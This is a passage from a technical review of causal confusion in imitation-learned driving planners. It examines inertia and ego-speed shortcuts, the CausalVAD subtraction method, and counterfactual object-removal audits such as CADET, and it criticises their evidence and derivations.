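In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that such failures happen but dispute that confounding explains them. In de Haan and colleagues' diagram, the confounder is the previous state and action, and the network receives both as inputs. If a model receives every common cause as an input, observing and intervening give the same answer. Plain behavioural cloning would then learn the expert's rule, given unlimited data covering every combination of inputs and a network flexible enough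 to represent that rule.

Spencer and colleagues attribute the problem to feedback instead. A planner's mistakes change its later inputs, and if it relies on its own last action, one wrong decision to brake leads to another. Suppose a planner errs with probability ε on each frame of the recordings. If mistakes didn't affect later inputs, it would make about Tε mistakes over T frames. With feedback, the worst case grows with T²ε, because one early mistake can cause mistakes on every frame that follows. For the model that copies the brake light, ε is 2/600 and T is 600, so Tε is 2 and T²ε is 1,200. Because 1,200 is more than the number of frames, the formula doesn't rule out a mistake on every frame.

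*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) instead identifies the confounder as the hazard on the road, which causes both the braking and the light. Whether the hazard is hidden depends on the sensors. If the camera captures it, as when a pedestrian is in view, the model has the information it needs, and more varied data should help. If the driver braked for something the camera missed, more footage from the same camera will not help. Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden common cause would do damage even with infinite data. An engineer therefore needs to know which case applies before choosing a remedy.

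### Why a stopped car stays stopped

The best-known form of causal confusion in driving is the inertia problem, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. At a 30-second red light, a recording at ten frames per second contains about 300 frames in which the car is stationary and the driver does nothing, and one in which the driver pulls away. A network that receives the car's speed can therefore learn that a speed of zero means no acceleration.

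Researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator and had them drive to set destinations. With more training data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stayed still. Training on 10 hours gave the best results in most scenarios, since the additional hours mostly repeated similar driving. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the problem of staying still is most evident in models that receive their own speed or previous commands. Each extra input creates more combinations of inputs, so more of them have very few recorded examples.

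A network that sees a single image needs the car's speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake, so removing the speed is not a good solution. Codevilla and colleagues kept it, but also trained the image-processing layers to estimate the speed from the picture, so that those layers would detect the traffic lights, bends and free space that normally determine it. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues call the technique "not a final solution". Two networks that differed only in their random starting point also behaved differently, with one tending to hit other vehicles and the other to stop for no reason.

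Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to select the causes before training the part of the system that sets the speed. They compressed an overhead view of the traffic into 128 numbers and kept the two that passed a Granger causality test, meaning that their past values improved the prediction of the car's future speed. In CARLA, the resulting system reduced failures from inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. But the test identifies true causes only if the 128 numbers include everything that influences the speed. If a hazard is missing, a number that merely reflects the driver's response to it can pass.

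### How far can a planner get on speed alone?

A car's speed is also evidence of what its driver has already seen. If the car is slowing down, there is probably a reason, and it will probably keep slowing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, measured how well a planner could do on the nuScenes recordings using this cue. They used open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car, so its decisions affect what happens next.

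Li and colleagues built a small network that used no cameras, only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a route command such as "turn left". Its planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.35 m from the recorded ones. The average was 0.37 m for VAD, a much larger planner that used scene information from six cameras as well as the car's motion. Almost three quarters of the data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. The network without cameras planned paths that hit the kerb more often than VAD's (2.93% against 2.47%), a measure that Li and colleagues added.

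They also altered VAD's inputs. With every camera image blank, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. With normal images but the speed input set to zero, the error rose to 6.16 m.

The second result is weaker evidence against the planner than it looks, because speed helps determine where a car will be in three seconds, and any sensible planner will go wrong if it receives a false speed. The blank images are stronger evidence, because a planner that hardly changes its path when the images are blank is responding to little on the road. If someone explains the planner's braking by pointing to the car ahead, that explanation is likely to be false, even in scenes where the driver did brake because of that car.

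The car's speed is hard to remove because VAD can receive it at two stages, first when turning the camera images into an overhead map of features and then when planning the path. Some versions that supposedly did without the speed still received it at the first stage. When Li and colleagues removed it there too, VAD's error rose from 0.72 to 1.25 m.

### Subtracting the context

The most explicit attempt to train confounding out of a planner is a modified version of VAD. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, start from the way VAD passes information between its stages. From the overhead map, VAD computes vectors (lists of numbers) that describe objects and road elements such as lane dividers. It uses both to predict how other road users will move, and then plans a path from those predictions and the road elements. Tang and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram and identify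 three sources of confounding:

- Objects occur together in the training images. Pedestrians often appear with pushchairs, for example, so the network may classify something as a pedestrian because a pushchair is nearby.
- The vectors for objects and road elements come from the same overhead map. This makes it hard to tell whether a road user's movement is a response to other traffic or to the road layout.
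- The planning stage receives correlated inputs. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down at junctions instead of for braking cars. It could then slow at an empty junction and react late to a car that brakes elsewhere.

Tang and colleagues propose correcting for the confounder with the backdoor formula, which averages over the confounder's states. Nobody has recorded context as a variable, so they construct a substitute. They run an already trained VAD over the whole training set, collect its vectors, and group similar ones with a clustering algorithm. The average of each group becomes a prototype. The resulting dictionary has ten prototypes for objects, three for road elements and six for the movements of road users. These numbers match the ten object classes and three road-element classes in the task, and the six possible movements that VAD predicts for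 each road user.

They then train a new network from scratch with two kinds of added module. One corrects the scores that decide an object's class. It compares the object's vector with the prototypes, estimates how much the context has contributed to each score, and subtracts that amount. The other corrects a vector S before the next stage uses it:

S_clean = S − G × C

C is the part of S that a weighted mixture of prototypes can reproduce, and G is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of C to remove. Tang and colleagues give the example of a bus that starts to move into the ego vehicle's lane. Vehicles on straight lanes nearly always go straight, so the bus's vector partly describes a straight lane. Subtracting the straight-lane prototype should make the bus's sideways movement stand out.

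### What the modified planner achieved

The comparison is with VAD-tiny, a smaller version of VAD.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Path error on nuScenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Path error when going straight | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| Path error when turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Collision rate on nuScenes | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Successful trips in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator | 14.18% | 19.42% |

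These are substantial improvements for modules that add only 6 milliseconds of computing time. The error fell more on turns, which are rare in the data, than on straight roads. Tang and colleagues describe 0.54 m as the lowest error in their comparison, but the comparison lists 0.34 m for a planner named ORION. Adding the modules to SparseDrive, a stronger planner, reduced its error by less, from 0.58 to 0.53 m. In Bench2Drive the modified planner still failed four out of five trips, while DriveMoE, which Tang and colleagues say was optimised for closed-loop driving, succeeded in 48.64%.

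To test whether the planner had become less dependent on its own speed, they gave it false values.

| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny's path error | CausalVAD's path error |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| One and a half times the true speed | 4.08 m | 3.26 m |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |

Setting the speed to zero increases both planners' errors about ninefold. Halving the speed or raising it by half increases CausalVAD's error by a slightly larger factor than VAD-tiny's. CausalVAD compares better when the added error is measured in metres, which is closer to what reliance means. Setting the speed to zero adds 4.26 m to CausalVAD's error and 6.20 m to VAD-tiny's, and the other two changes also add less to CausalVAD's. By this measure, CausalVAD's reliance on speed is between a fifth and a third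 lower than VAD-tiny's, so most of it remains.

The gap is wide only at 100 m/s, or 360 km/h, a speed that no car in the recordings came near. At that speed, the version of VAD that Li and colleagues tested missed by 208 m, roughly the error one would expect if it relied fully on the speed it was given. VAD-tiny and CausalVAD both rely on that input less, CausalVAD least of all. Tang and colleagues defend the extreme values as a stress test of whether the planner checks its speed against the camera images. The result suggests some check of this kind, or at least a limit on how much a strange input can change the plan, but it provides little evidence about ordinary braking.

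It is also unclear why the modules should reduce reliance on speed at all, because the dictionary contains no prototypes for the ego vehicle's motion. Tang and colleagues say that VAD-tiny doesn't receive the ego vehicle's status. But changing the speed alters its plan by several metres, so the planner must still be using speed, probably through the step that builds its overhead map, as Li and colleagues found.

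### Does the subtraction adjust for a confounder?

Two of the three problems in Tang and colleagues' diagram involve no hidden confounder. The stage that predicts movement receives both the objects and the road elements, and the planning stage receives both the road elements and the predicted movements. Having both inputs already blocks the backdoor paths that Tang and colleagues draw between them. Spencer and colleagues made the same objection about the brake light. It is still hard to determine how much each input matters when both usually point to the same output, and only data in which they point to different outputs can settle that.

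Unrecorded context is a more serious problem, and clusters of learned features are a doubtful substitute for it. The cluster prototypes come from a planner trained on the same biased recordings. With ten clusters for ten classes of object, a prototype may just as easily represent a typical pedestrian as the surroundings in which pedestrians appear. *CADET*, which audits planners without retraining them, argues that methods of this kind have no external criterion for what counts as spurious. If the driver braked for something outside the camera's view, no vector or cluster will contain it.

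Training doesn't supply the missing criterion for identifying wrong cues either. The modified network minimises the same loss as the original VAD, so training rewards it only for matching the recordings, even where a shortcut helps it do so. Tang and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed because the network could otherwise shrink them to nothing and avoid the correction. But the network also learns how much to subtract, so it can still avoid the correction by subtracting little or nothing. The modules may well steer training towards a better solution even without this criterion, as design changes often do.

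Tang and colleagues answer some of this in the supplement to their paper, where they describe the method as a tractable approximation of backdoor adjustment and not a proof that it finds the causal effect. Their derivation assumes that the network's internal scores are a sum of two parts, one caused by the scene S and one due to the context z:

φ(S, z) ≈ φ_causal(S) + λ φ_spur(z)

Using a standard approximation for moving an average inside the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), they obtain the result of an intervention:

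P(Y | do(S)) ≈ softmax(φ_causal(S) + E_z[φ_spur(z)])

where E_z is the average over all contexts. They then say that an ordinary network, trained on biased data, produces the scores φ_causal(S) + E_z[φ_spur(z)], and that subtracting the second term recovers the causal part. But these are the same scores as in the line above. If both statements were true, the ordinary network would already give the right answer to the intervention, and the subtraction would spoil it.

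The derivation can be repaired. Conditioning on a scene, unlike intervening on it, averages over the contexts that usually accompany that scene, so an ordinary network's scores should contain this average. The modules estimate a context that depends on the scene, and subtracting that estimate leaves φ_causal(S), which differs from the desired scores only by a constant that the network could learn.

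Even so, the repaired version works only if the two parts add together, and in traffic they often don't. In the earlier junction example, braking by the lead car raises the probability that the ego vehicle brakes from 0.7 to 0.9 at a red light and from 0.1 to 0.5 otherwise. On the log-odds scale, which softmax scores use, these increases are 1.35 and 2.20, so no single amount subtracted for the light would be correct in both situations.

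### Can subtraction remove a real cause?

The light in that example is context for the lead car, but it is also a reason to stop. The backdoor formula correctly gives the average effect of the lead car, but it would be a poor rule for driving, because a planner has to respond to the light in front of it rather than average over all the lights it might have met. With no braking car ahead, the formula gives a braking probability of 0.34 whatever the light shows, whereas the human driver brakes with probability 0.7 if the light is red.

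Tang and colleagues use the learned numbers G to prevent the modules from removing too much information. They point out that the modified planner detects objects slightly better than VAD-tiny. That shows the information survives in the network, but not that the planning stage still uses it. The improvement on turns is better evidence that it does, since a planner that had lost the road layout would probably turn badly.

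Tang and colleagues also added random noise to the planner's information about other road users or the road. With the most noise on the road elements, VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 m, while CausalVAD's rose only from 0.54 to 0.86 m. They take this as proof that the modules have cut the spurious links. But noise on the road elements also disturbs their legitimate influence on the path, so a planner would be more stable under this test either if it had learned to ignore misleading associations or if it relied less on the road elements.

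Simple controls would help separate these possibilities. The modules add 4.7 million parameters to a network of 119 million, and nobody has reported what happens if the dictionary contains random vectors instead of prototypes. The choice of clustering algorithm made almost no difference, with errors of 0.53 or 0.54 m, and changing the number of prototypes raised the error to 0.58 m at most. Tang and colleagues interpret the first result as robustness, but it would also be expected if the dictionary's contents mattered little.

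### Hiding inputs, splitting the target and unrecorded causes

An easier approach, called dropout, is to hide a suspicious input during part of the training so that the network can't depend on it. According to *CADET*, the planners PLUTO and PlanTF use versions of dropout that remove the car ahead or mask the ego vehicle's own state. Tang and colleagues argue that dropout discards valid information about speed along with the shortcut, but they did not test it against an alternative. De Haan and colleagues did, on their own tasks, and found that dropout helped on both control tasks and in one of the three games, though less than finding the causes by experiment.

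Dropout also requires someone to know which input to hide. This is easy for the dashboard light, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that covering it would greatly improve the driving. Speed and the car ahead are harder to handle because each is a real cause as well as a shortcut. Hiding them some of the time reduces the network's reliance on them, but the network should still rely on them to some degree, and dropout doesn't show how much.

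*CausalDrive* (2026) changes what the network has to imitate. It constructs the car's nominal path from the route, the map and the vehicle's current state, and trains the network to learn this path separately from "driving style", meaning how the vehicle follows, yields to or overtakes others. It separates them because different combinations can produce nearly the same recorded path, so the recorded path alone doesn't show what each contributed. The division has an outside basis, since the nominal path comes from a map and not from clusters of features. But it is too coarse to separate the causes at the junction, because responses to the lead car and to a pedestrian would both count as style.

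None of these methods can recover a cause that the recordings lack. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows when this matters in a simulated recommendation system where the expert knew things that the recordings left out. The imitator did as well as possible when the hidden circumstances were as common as in the recordings, but got worse as their frequency changed. A planner might similarly drive well in the city where engineers recorded its data and fail in another, even if its cameras can't detect any difference between the two.

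Statisticians sometimes handle a hidden confounder with an instrumental variable, which influences the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a naive analysis could conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs affect ticket prices but not the demand for travel, so researchers can measure the effect of price from how sales change after fuel costs do. Shao extends the mathematics to imitation learning when the expert can see some of what the recordings omit, and proves how quickly the method improves with more data. The imitation tests used ticket pricing and simulated robots.

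In traffic, a suitable instrumental variable would have to make the lead car brake without giving the ego driver any other reason to brake. Most candidates fail because the road, lights and weather affect both drivers. A lead driver's habit of braking early might qualify, but driving logs seldom identify the driver ahead.

### Does better driving mean better explanations?

Tang and colleagues present their planner, CausalVAD, as more faithful as well as safer. In their main illustration, another vehicle cuts in. VAD-tiny fails to slow down, and its attention map highlights the ego vehicle's own past path. CausalVAD brakes, and its map highlights the vehicle cutting in. Senna, a planner that explains its decisions in words, also acts safely, but its explanation cites low clearance under an overpass, a problem that does not exist. A second illustration shows that CausalVAD's internal vectors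 form separate groups for going straight, turning left and turning right.

This is weak evidence about explanations. The groups show that the network represents its planned direction, but they don't show why it brakes. Kim and Canny found that attention maps often highlight things that don't affect the output. Tang and colleagues don't report testing whether the planner still brakes when the vehicle that cuts in is removed.

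Driving scores can't show which cues a planner relies on, because that reliance can change with hardly any effect on the score. When *CADET* suppressed the irrelevant road users that SparseDrive relied on, the standard open-loop errors changed by less than 0.1 m. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that many planners built on vision-language models drive better in closed-loop tests than earlier planners, but that the usual metrics don't show whether the improvement comes from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language.

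Even if training fully succeeded, it would correct only the planner. An explanation method that scores inputs by their correlations would still attribute a stop at a red light partly to a waiting pedestrian.

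## Does removing or changing an object reveal what the vehicle reacted to?

To measure reliance directly, a tester can delete or alter one element of a scene, run the driving model again without retraining it, and see how far the plan moves:

r_i = ‖f(x) − f(x without i)‖

Here f(x) is the plan for scene x, i is the deleted object, and the bars stand for the distance between the two plans. Repeating the deletion for every object ranks the objects by influence. An object that the model does not use scores zero, even if it often appears alongside the real cause.

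### Finding the object a driver stops for

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used an early version of the test to explain the behaviour of human drivers. They trained a network to predict, from about a second of front-camera video, whether the driver would go or stop. The video came from Honda's recordings of ordinary driving. When the network predicted a stop, the researchers hid one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and reran the network after each removal. They picked the object whose removal gave the highest score for "go".

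During training, they also deleted a random object from scenes where the driver had kept going, and assumed that the driver would still have kept going. They could not make a similar assumption about stops. When the car ahead has stopped at a red light, deleting that car doesn't reveal whether the driver would still have stopped, because the light is still red.

The table compares removal with other ways of choosing the object. Each figure is the percentage of correct choices, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the chosen object's box had to match the labelled box.

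| Reason for the driver's reaction | Random choice | Highest attention | Filtered attention | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 5.5 | 8.9 | 62.7 | 81.0 |
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4 | 20.1 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 27.0 |

"Filtered attention" is adapted from Kim and Canny's method, which also masks parts of the image, so its results are the closest to those of removal.

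The methods in the table used different networks. Li, Chan and Chen (2021), in *DROID*, made a fairer comparison by testing two methods on a single network. One chose the object with the highest attention weight, and the other chose the object whose removal had the most effect. The removal method was right more often for crossing vehicles (32.5% against 25.0%), parked vehicles (28.4% against 18.7%) and pedestrians (12.9% against 9.6%). In congestion the two methods were almost equal, at 57.5% and 57.4%.

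These percentages don't measure how well removal identifies what the network relied on. The correct answers came from annotators, who marked the closest object of the type that had made the driver react. If a pedestrian is crossing but the network reacts to a parked car, removal will correctly pick out the car, but this will count as an error. This may have happened often, because the software detected about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian, and the researchers suspect that this imbalance made the network favour vehicles.

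### Deleting an input is different from changing it

*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to a model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The model turns camera and laser measurements into an overhead map of features. It also receives data directly from the simulator, such as the route and the colour of the traffic lights. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the model drive. Its driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

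| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Overhead features | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| List of obstacles | 94.86 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |

The researchers conclude that the list of obstacles is insignificant to the final plan. But the overhead features also show obstacles, so the model may use the list and still be able to plan without it. Their gradient measurements suggest this, because the model became more sensitive to the list when something blocked the vehicle's path. An average over whole routes can hide the effect of an input that matters only at certain moments.

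Deleting either the route or the target point ruined the driving, but altering just one of them hardly affected where the car went. Altering both together made the car follow the false directions, even towards the edge of the road. The route's influence therefore depends on what replaces it, just as an attribution score depends on its baseline.

The most useful result for the junction is that the car braked before the stop line when the researchers changed a green light to red. This shows that the model responds to the light's colour. But the simulator supplied that colour as data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a camera-based planner would notice the light.

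### Painting objects out of street photographs

Real street scenes have no such list of inputs to edit, so the tester has to change the picture. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Do They See?*, using a method they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They took the frame with the most visible objects from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. Software outlined each object, and Google's Gemini image editor replaced it with plausible background. This produced 3,062 edited pictures, each with one object missing.

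The researchers gave the original and edited pictures to Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. Because the model samples its paths at random, they averaged the samples for each picture and ran the experiment with three random seeds. They measured an object's influence as the average distance between the mean paths with and without it.

| Object | Number removed | Mean influence | How often it had the most influence in its scene |
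|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | Never |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 5.0% |

Much of this pattern is what one would hope for. Buses and trucks block the road and hide what is behind them. Traffic lights occupy few pixels but have more influence on average than cars or people. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 m on average, compared with 0.23 m for a green one, although software could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

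Other responses are hard to justify, and Panda and colleagues write that such cases "seem to be the rule, not the exception". In one scene, an object that the software labelled a tennis racket had the most influence. Elsewhere, a pedestrian who had already crossed had more influence than one stepping into the vehicle's path, and a traffic light facing away from the camera had more influence than the car immediately ahead.

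The rankings may be too unstable to support that conclusion. Only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there when the seed changed, and an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average across the three runs. With about 15 objects per scene, a random order would vary by about seven places, so the rankings contain some information but also a lot of noise. A tester could measure the noise by running the model on the same unedited picture with different seeds. If editing an object moves the path less than changing the seed does, the test has not shown that the object had any influence.

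Panda and colleagues also report that 49.3% of the removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's, which they interpret as a sign that the model does not simply follow the most safety-critical road user. But about half would do so even if removals moved the path in random directions. The largest improvements are more informative. In one scene, removing either of two cars reduced the error by about 2 m or more, which suggests that the model was reacting too strongly to them.

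### Did the model react to the missing object or to the edit?

A model's output can depend on how an object is removed. In their 2020 experiments, Li, Chan and Chen found that hiding any one of a group of pedestrians greatly raised the network's score for "go", even though the others were still in the way. They suspected that their masking technique was also weakening the neighbouring pedestrians in the network's internal features. When they painted the pedestrians out by hand instead, the scores for "go" were lower, as they should have been.

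Panda and colleagues chose realistic painting to avoid such problems, and they maintain a second set of editing tools as an alternative to Gemini. They also compared the model's internal vectors for the edited patch with those for the original, using 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and is never negative. In the layers that process the image, they got about −10⁻⁷, and they interpret the minus sign as evidence that the painted patch is more self-consistent than the original. But a number that small is typical of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Taken literally, it means that these layers did not distinguish a picture with a bus from one without, so the measurement itself may be faulty.

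A more convincing check would be a sham edit, in which the image editor repaints a patch of empty road. If the plan moves as far as it does when the editor removes a car, the repainting itself caused the shift. Panda and colleagues don't report such a control. A sham edit would be especially useful here because objects with more influence also tended to need larger edits. The top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second covered 13,932.

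Manalu and colleagues took more precautions. They had five people rate the results of three removal tools and chose the tool with the best average, 4.61 out of 5, which also erases shadows and reflections. They corrected the object's outlines by hand and removed the object from every relevant frame and camera view. Panda and colleagues, by contrast, gave Alpamayo a single still image and blanked its other cameras, so their results may not describe how the model behaves in normal use.

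When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from a scene, the models' written reasoning stopped mentioning it, but the path didn't always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 gave a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. Without the truck, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed about the same, so the truck evidently didn't determine the path. The experiment can't identify what did, because the researchers removed only the object named in the reasoning.

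Researchers can also describe the change in words instead of editing the image. Chembu and colleagues ask models to suppose that a person steps off the kerb, say whether they would need to brake or steer, and plan a new path. This avoids image-editing errors, but it tests whether a model can reason about an imagined event, and a model that does this well might still react to the wrong things on the road.

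### Which of the model's reactions are unjustified?

Even a perfect edit would show only that a model relied on an object. *CADET*, an audit method from the carmaker Geely, adds an estimate of whether the object could physically matter. It works inside the planner, on the vectors that represent detected road users, so it needs no image editing. The audit blanks one vector at a time, recomputes the plan and measures the change. Dividing each change by the largest in the same frame gives an influence I between 0 and 1.

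The estimate of physical relevance, known as the prior, is

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

- c is the detector's confidence that the object is there.
- π is the overlap between the object's current or predicted position and the strip of road that the ego vehicle will use.
- τ is the urgency of a possible collision. It rises towards 1 as the time to collision shrinks, and is 0 if the object is not on a collision course.
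- ω is a weight for the type of object, which is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

The audit looks for objects with high influence and a low prior:

score = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

Here σ measures how much an object's influence varies between environments such as sun, rain and night, and λ sets how much that variation counts. If ρ is at least 0.6, the audit sets the score to zero, so it never flags an object that is clearly in the way. It flags any other object whose score exceeds 0.5.

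Nobody knows for certain which of a real planner's reactions are unjustified, so the researchers generated 400 artificial scenes and wrote a simple planner with two deliberate faults. It brakes for roadside mailboxes in any weather and for billboards only when it is sunny. It also brakes for real hazards, with extra caution for pedestrians at night and for vehicles cutting in when it rains. The table shows the result of applying the formula, without its last factor, to the average values for each type of object.

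| Object | Influence I | Prior ρ | I × (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the lane or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | Protected |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | Protected |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged on average |

The billboard's average influence is low because the planner ignores billboards at night and in the rain. Its influence is much higher in sunny scenes, so the audit can flag it there.

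### Why a cue that misleads everywhere is hard to find

The researchers compared the F1 score with its two components, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were false cues, and recall is the share of false cues that the method flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
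| Prior alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Stability across environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

An object's influence on the planner is not enough to identify the main cause of the vehicle's behaviour, because the planner reacts to mailboxes about as strongly as to vehicles in its lane. A method that flags strong reactions will flag both.

The stability test assumes that a real cause should have the same influence in all conditions, while an accidental link should appear only in some. A pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake in any weather, but a billboard that predicts braking only in the sun is probably a coincidence. The test therefore flags influential types of object whose influence differs between sun, rain and night. It flags the billboard but not the mailbox, whose influence is the same in all three. It also wrongly flags pedestrians and vehicles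 cutting in, because the planner sensibly reacts to them more strongly in some conditions.

Adding more scenes of the same kind wouldn't help. If drivers brake near mailboxes in every recorded environment, the mailbox looks exactly like a stable cause. One remedy is to find an environment where mailboxes and braking don't occur together, such as a town where mailboxes stand far from junctions. The other is to use knowledge from outside the recordings, as the prior does by treating a stationary object beside the lane as no threat. The prior isn't enough on its own, because it also flags hundreds of trees that the planner already ignores.

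The full formula's stability term had no effect in these 400 scenes because the audit covered each object in only one environment, so the F1 of 0.92 comes from influence and the prior. The researchers tested the stability term separately on 2,000 artificial objects whose influence, prior and variability they had set. The term raised recall from 0.19 to 0.77 for cues that mislead only in some environments. But the researchers had given those cues high variability and the real causes low variability, so the result mainly confirms that the formula works as intended.

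### Auditing a real planner

*CADET* audited SparseDrive on 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 detected road users. Removing a relevant road user (prior of at least 0.6) changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an irrelevant one (prior below 0.2). The ratio of about 9.5 mentioned earlier comes from these averages before rounding.

The exceptions come from comparing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame, which changed the plan by 4.8% on average, with the average relevant one. This makes the planner look worse than a like-for-like comparison would. Each frame contains about 50 road users, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of many small effects will be well above their average even if the differences are only noise. The result shows that some supposedly irrelevant road users noticeably change the plan, but not that SparseDrive generally confuses them with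 real hazards.

Dividing by the largest influence in the frame also means that one object always has an influence of exactly 1, even if it barely changes the plan. If that object's prior is below 0.2, its score will be above 0.8 and the audit will flag it. This can happen even in frames with no relevant road users. There were at least 17 of these, because one part of the audit counted only 64 relevant road users in the 81 frames. Requiring a minimum absolute change in the plan would prevent the audit from flagging objects that barely affect it.

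Blanking an object's vector may also leave information about the object in other vectors. The audit reruns only SparseDrive's planning stage and reuses the vectors that earlier stages computed with the object present. If a following car's vector reflects the presence of the car in front, blanking the front car's vector doesn't erase that information. The audit also clears the planner's memory before each frame, so it can't measure reactions that depend on several seconds of motion.

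### A test that the repair cannot fail

*CADET* can also hide the objects it flags and have the planner replan. If this repair works, the plan should change less when irrelevant objects are removed. The obvious test is to delete every object with a low prior and measure how much the plan changes, where a score of 1 means no change.

The researchers point out that this test can be circular. If a repair hides every object with a low prior, the test deletes objects already hidden from the planner, so the plan stays the same and the score is exactly 1.00, whether or not the prior was right. They therefore designed a second test, which inserts a new object well clear of the lane and compares the plans with and without it.

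| Repair | Score when deleting low-prior objects | Score when inserting an object | Objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | None |
| Hide everything with a low prior | 1.00 | 0.99 | 67% |
| Hide what the audit flags | 0.98 | 0.97 | 13% |

The insertion test removes the circularity, but a repair can still raise its score by hiding most of the scene. The researchers therefore argue that a stability score means little unless it is reported with the share of objects hidden and the accuracy of the flags.

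For SparseDrive, the paper reports only the version of the score that depends on the prior. Hiding the flagged road users raised this score from 0.887 to 0.896, but the paper describes such scores as upper bounds on the true effect. The planner's average path error also rose, from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and its collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. The repair may have removed some useful information, and the real frames have no labels that could settle the matter.

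### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The artificial planner makes the audit's task easier because it brakes for objects on a collision course or entering the lane, the same criteria the prior uses. The F1 of 0.92 therefore measures how well the audit works when its definition of relevance is correct. Even then, F1 fell to 0.61 for a version of the planner that relied only weakly on the false cues.

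On real roads, the definition can be wrong. A warning sign on the verge may be a good reason to slow down, but it won't overlap the vehicle's path or collide with it. Its π and τ are both zero, so its prior is zero whatever weight ω it gets. If the audit covered signs, it would flag a planner for obeying one. The same applies to a red light beside the road, which is the best reason to stop in the junction example. SparseDrive's audit avoids this problem with signs and lights because it examines only detected road users, but the problem would still arise with a police officer directing traffic from the pavement.

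The designers could add traffic rules to the prior, but they would need more and more rules to cover lights, signs, gestures and hazards that have not yet entered the road. The prior would then be a theory of what warrants each action, and the audit's conclusions could be no better than that theory.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each recording from Waymo's automated vehicles and mark every road user that influenced the vehicle. The researchers treated any road user with at least one vote as relevant, and 24% of those had only one. They then deleted all the others from the data given to models that predict the vehicle's path. The prediction error changed by an average of 25% to 38% of its original size, so the models depended on road users that none of the five people had marked. However, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant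 on average, so deleting the rest left unusually empty streets, which may itself have affected the models.

Human labels are also a poor guide to what a particular planner does. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car that stops before a junction to let the ego vehicle pass. Annotators of an existing data set would label the car important because it could be dangerous, but Autoware, the open-source driving software in the experiment, planned exactly the same path with and without it. Both results are reasonable, because the annotators judge which objects deserve attention, while the experiment tests whether the car's presence changes the plan.

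### When removing one object changes nothing

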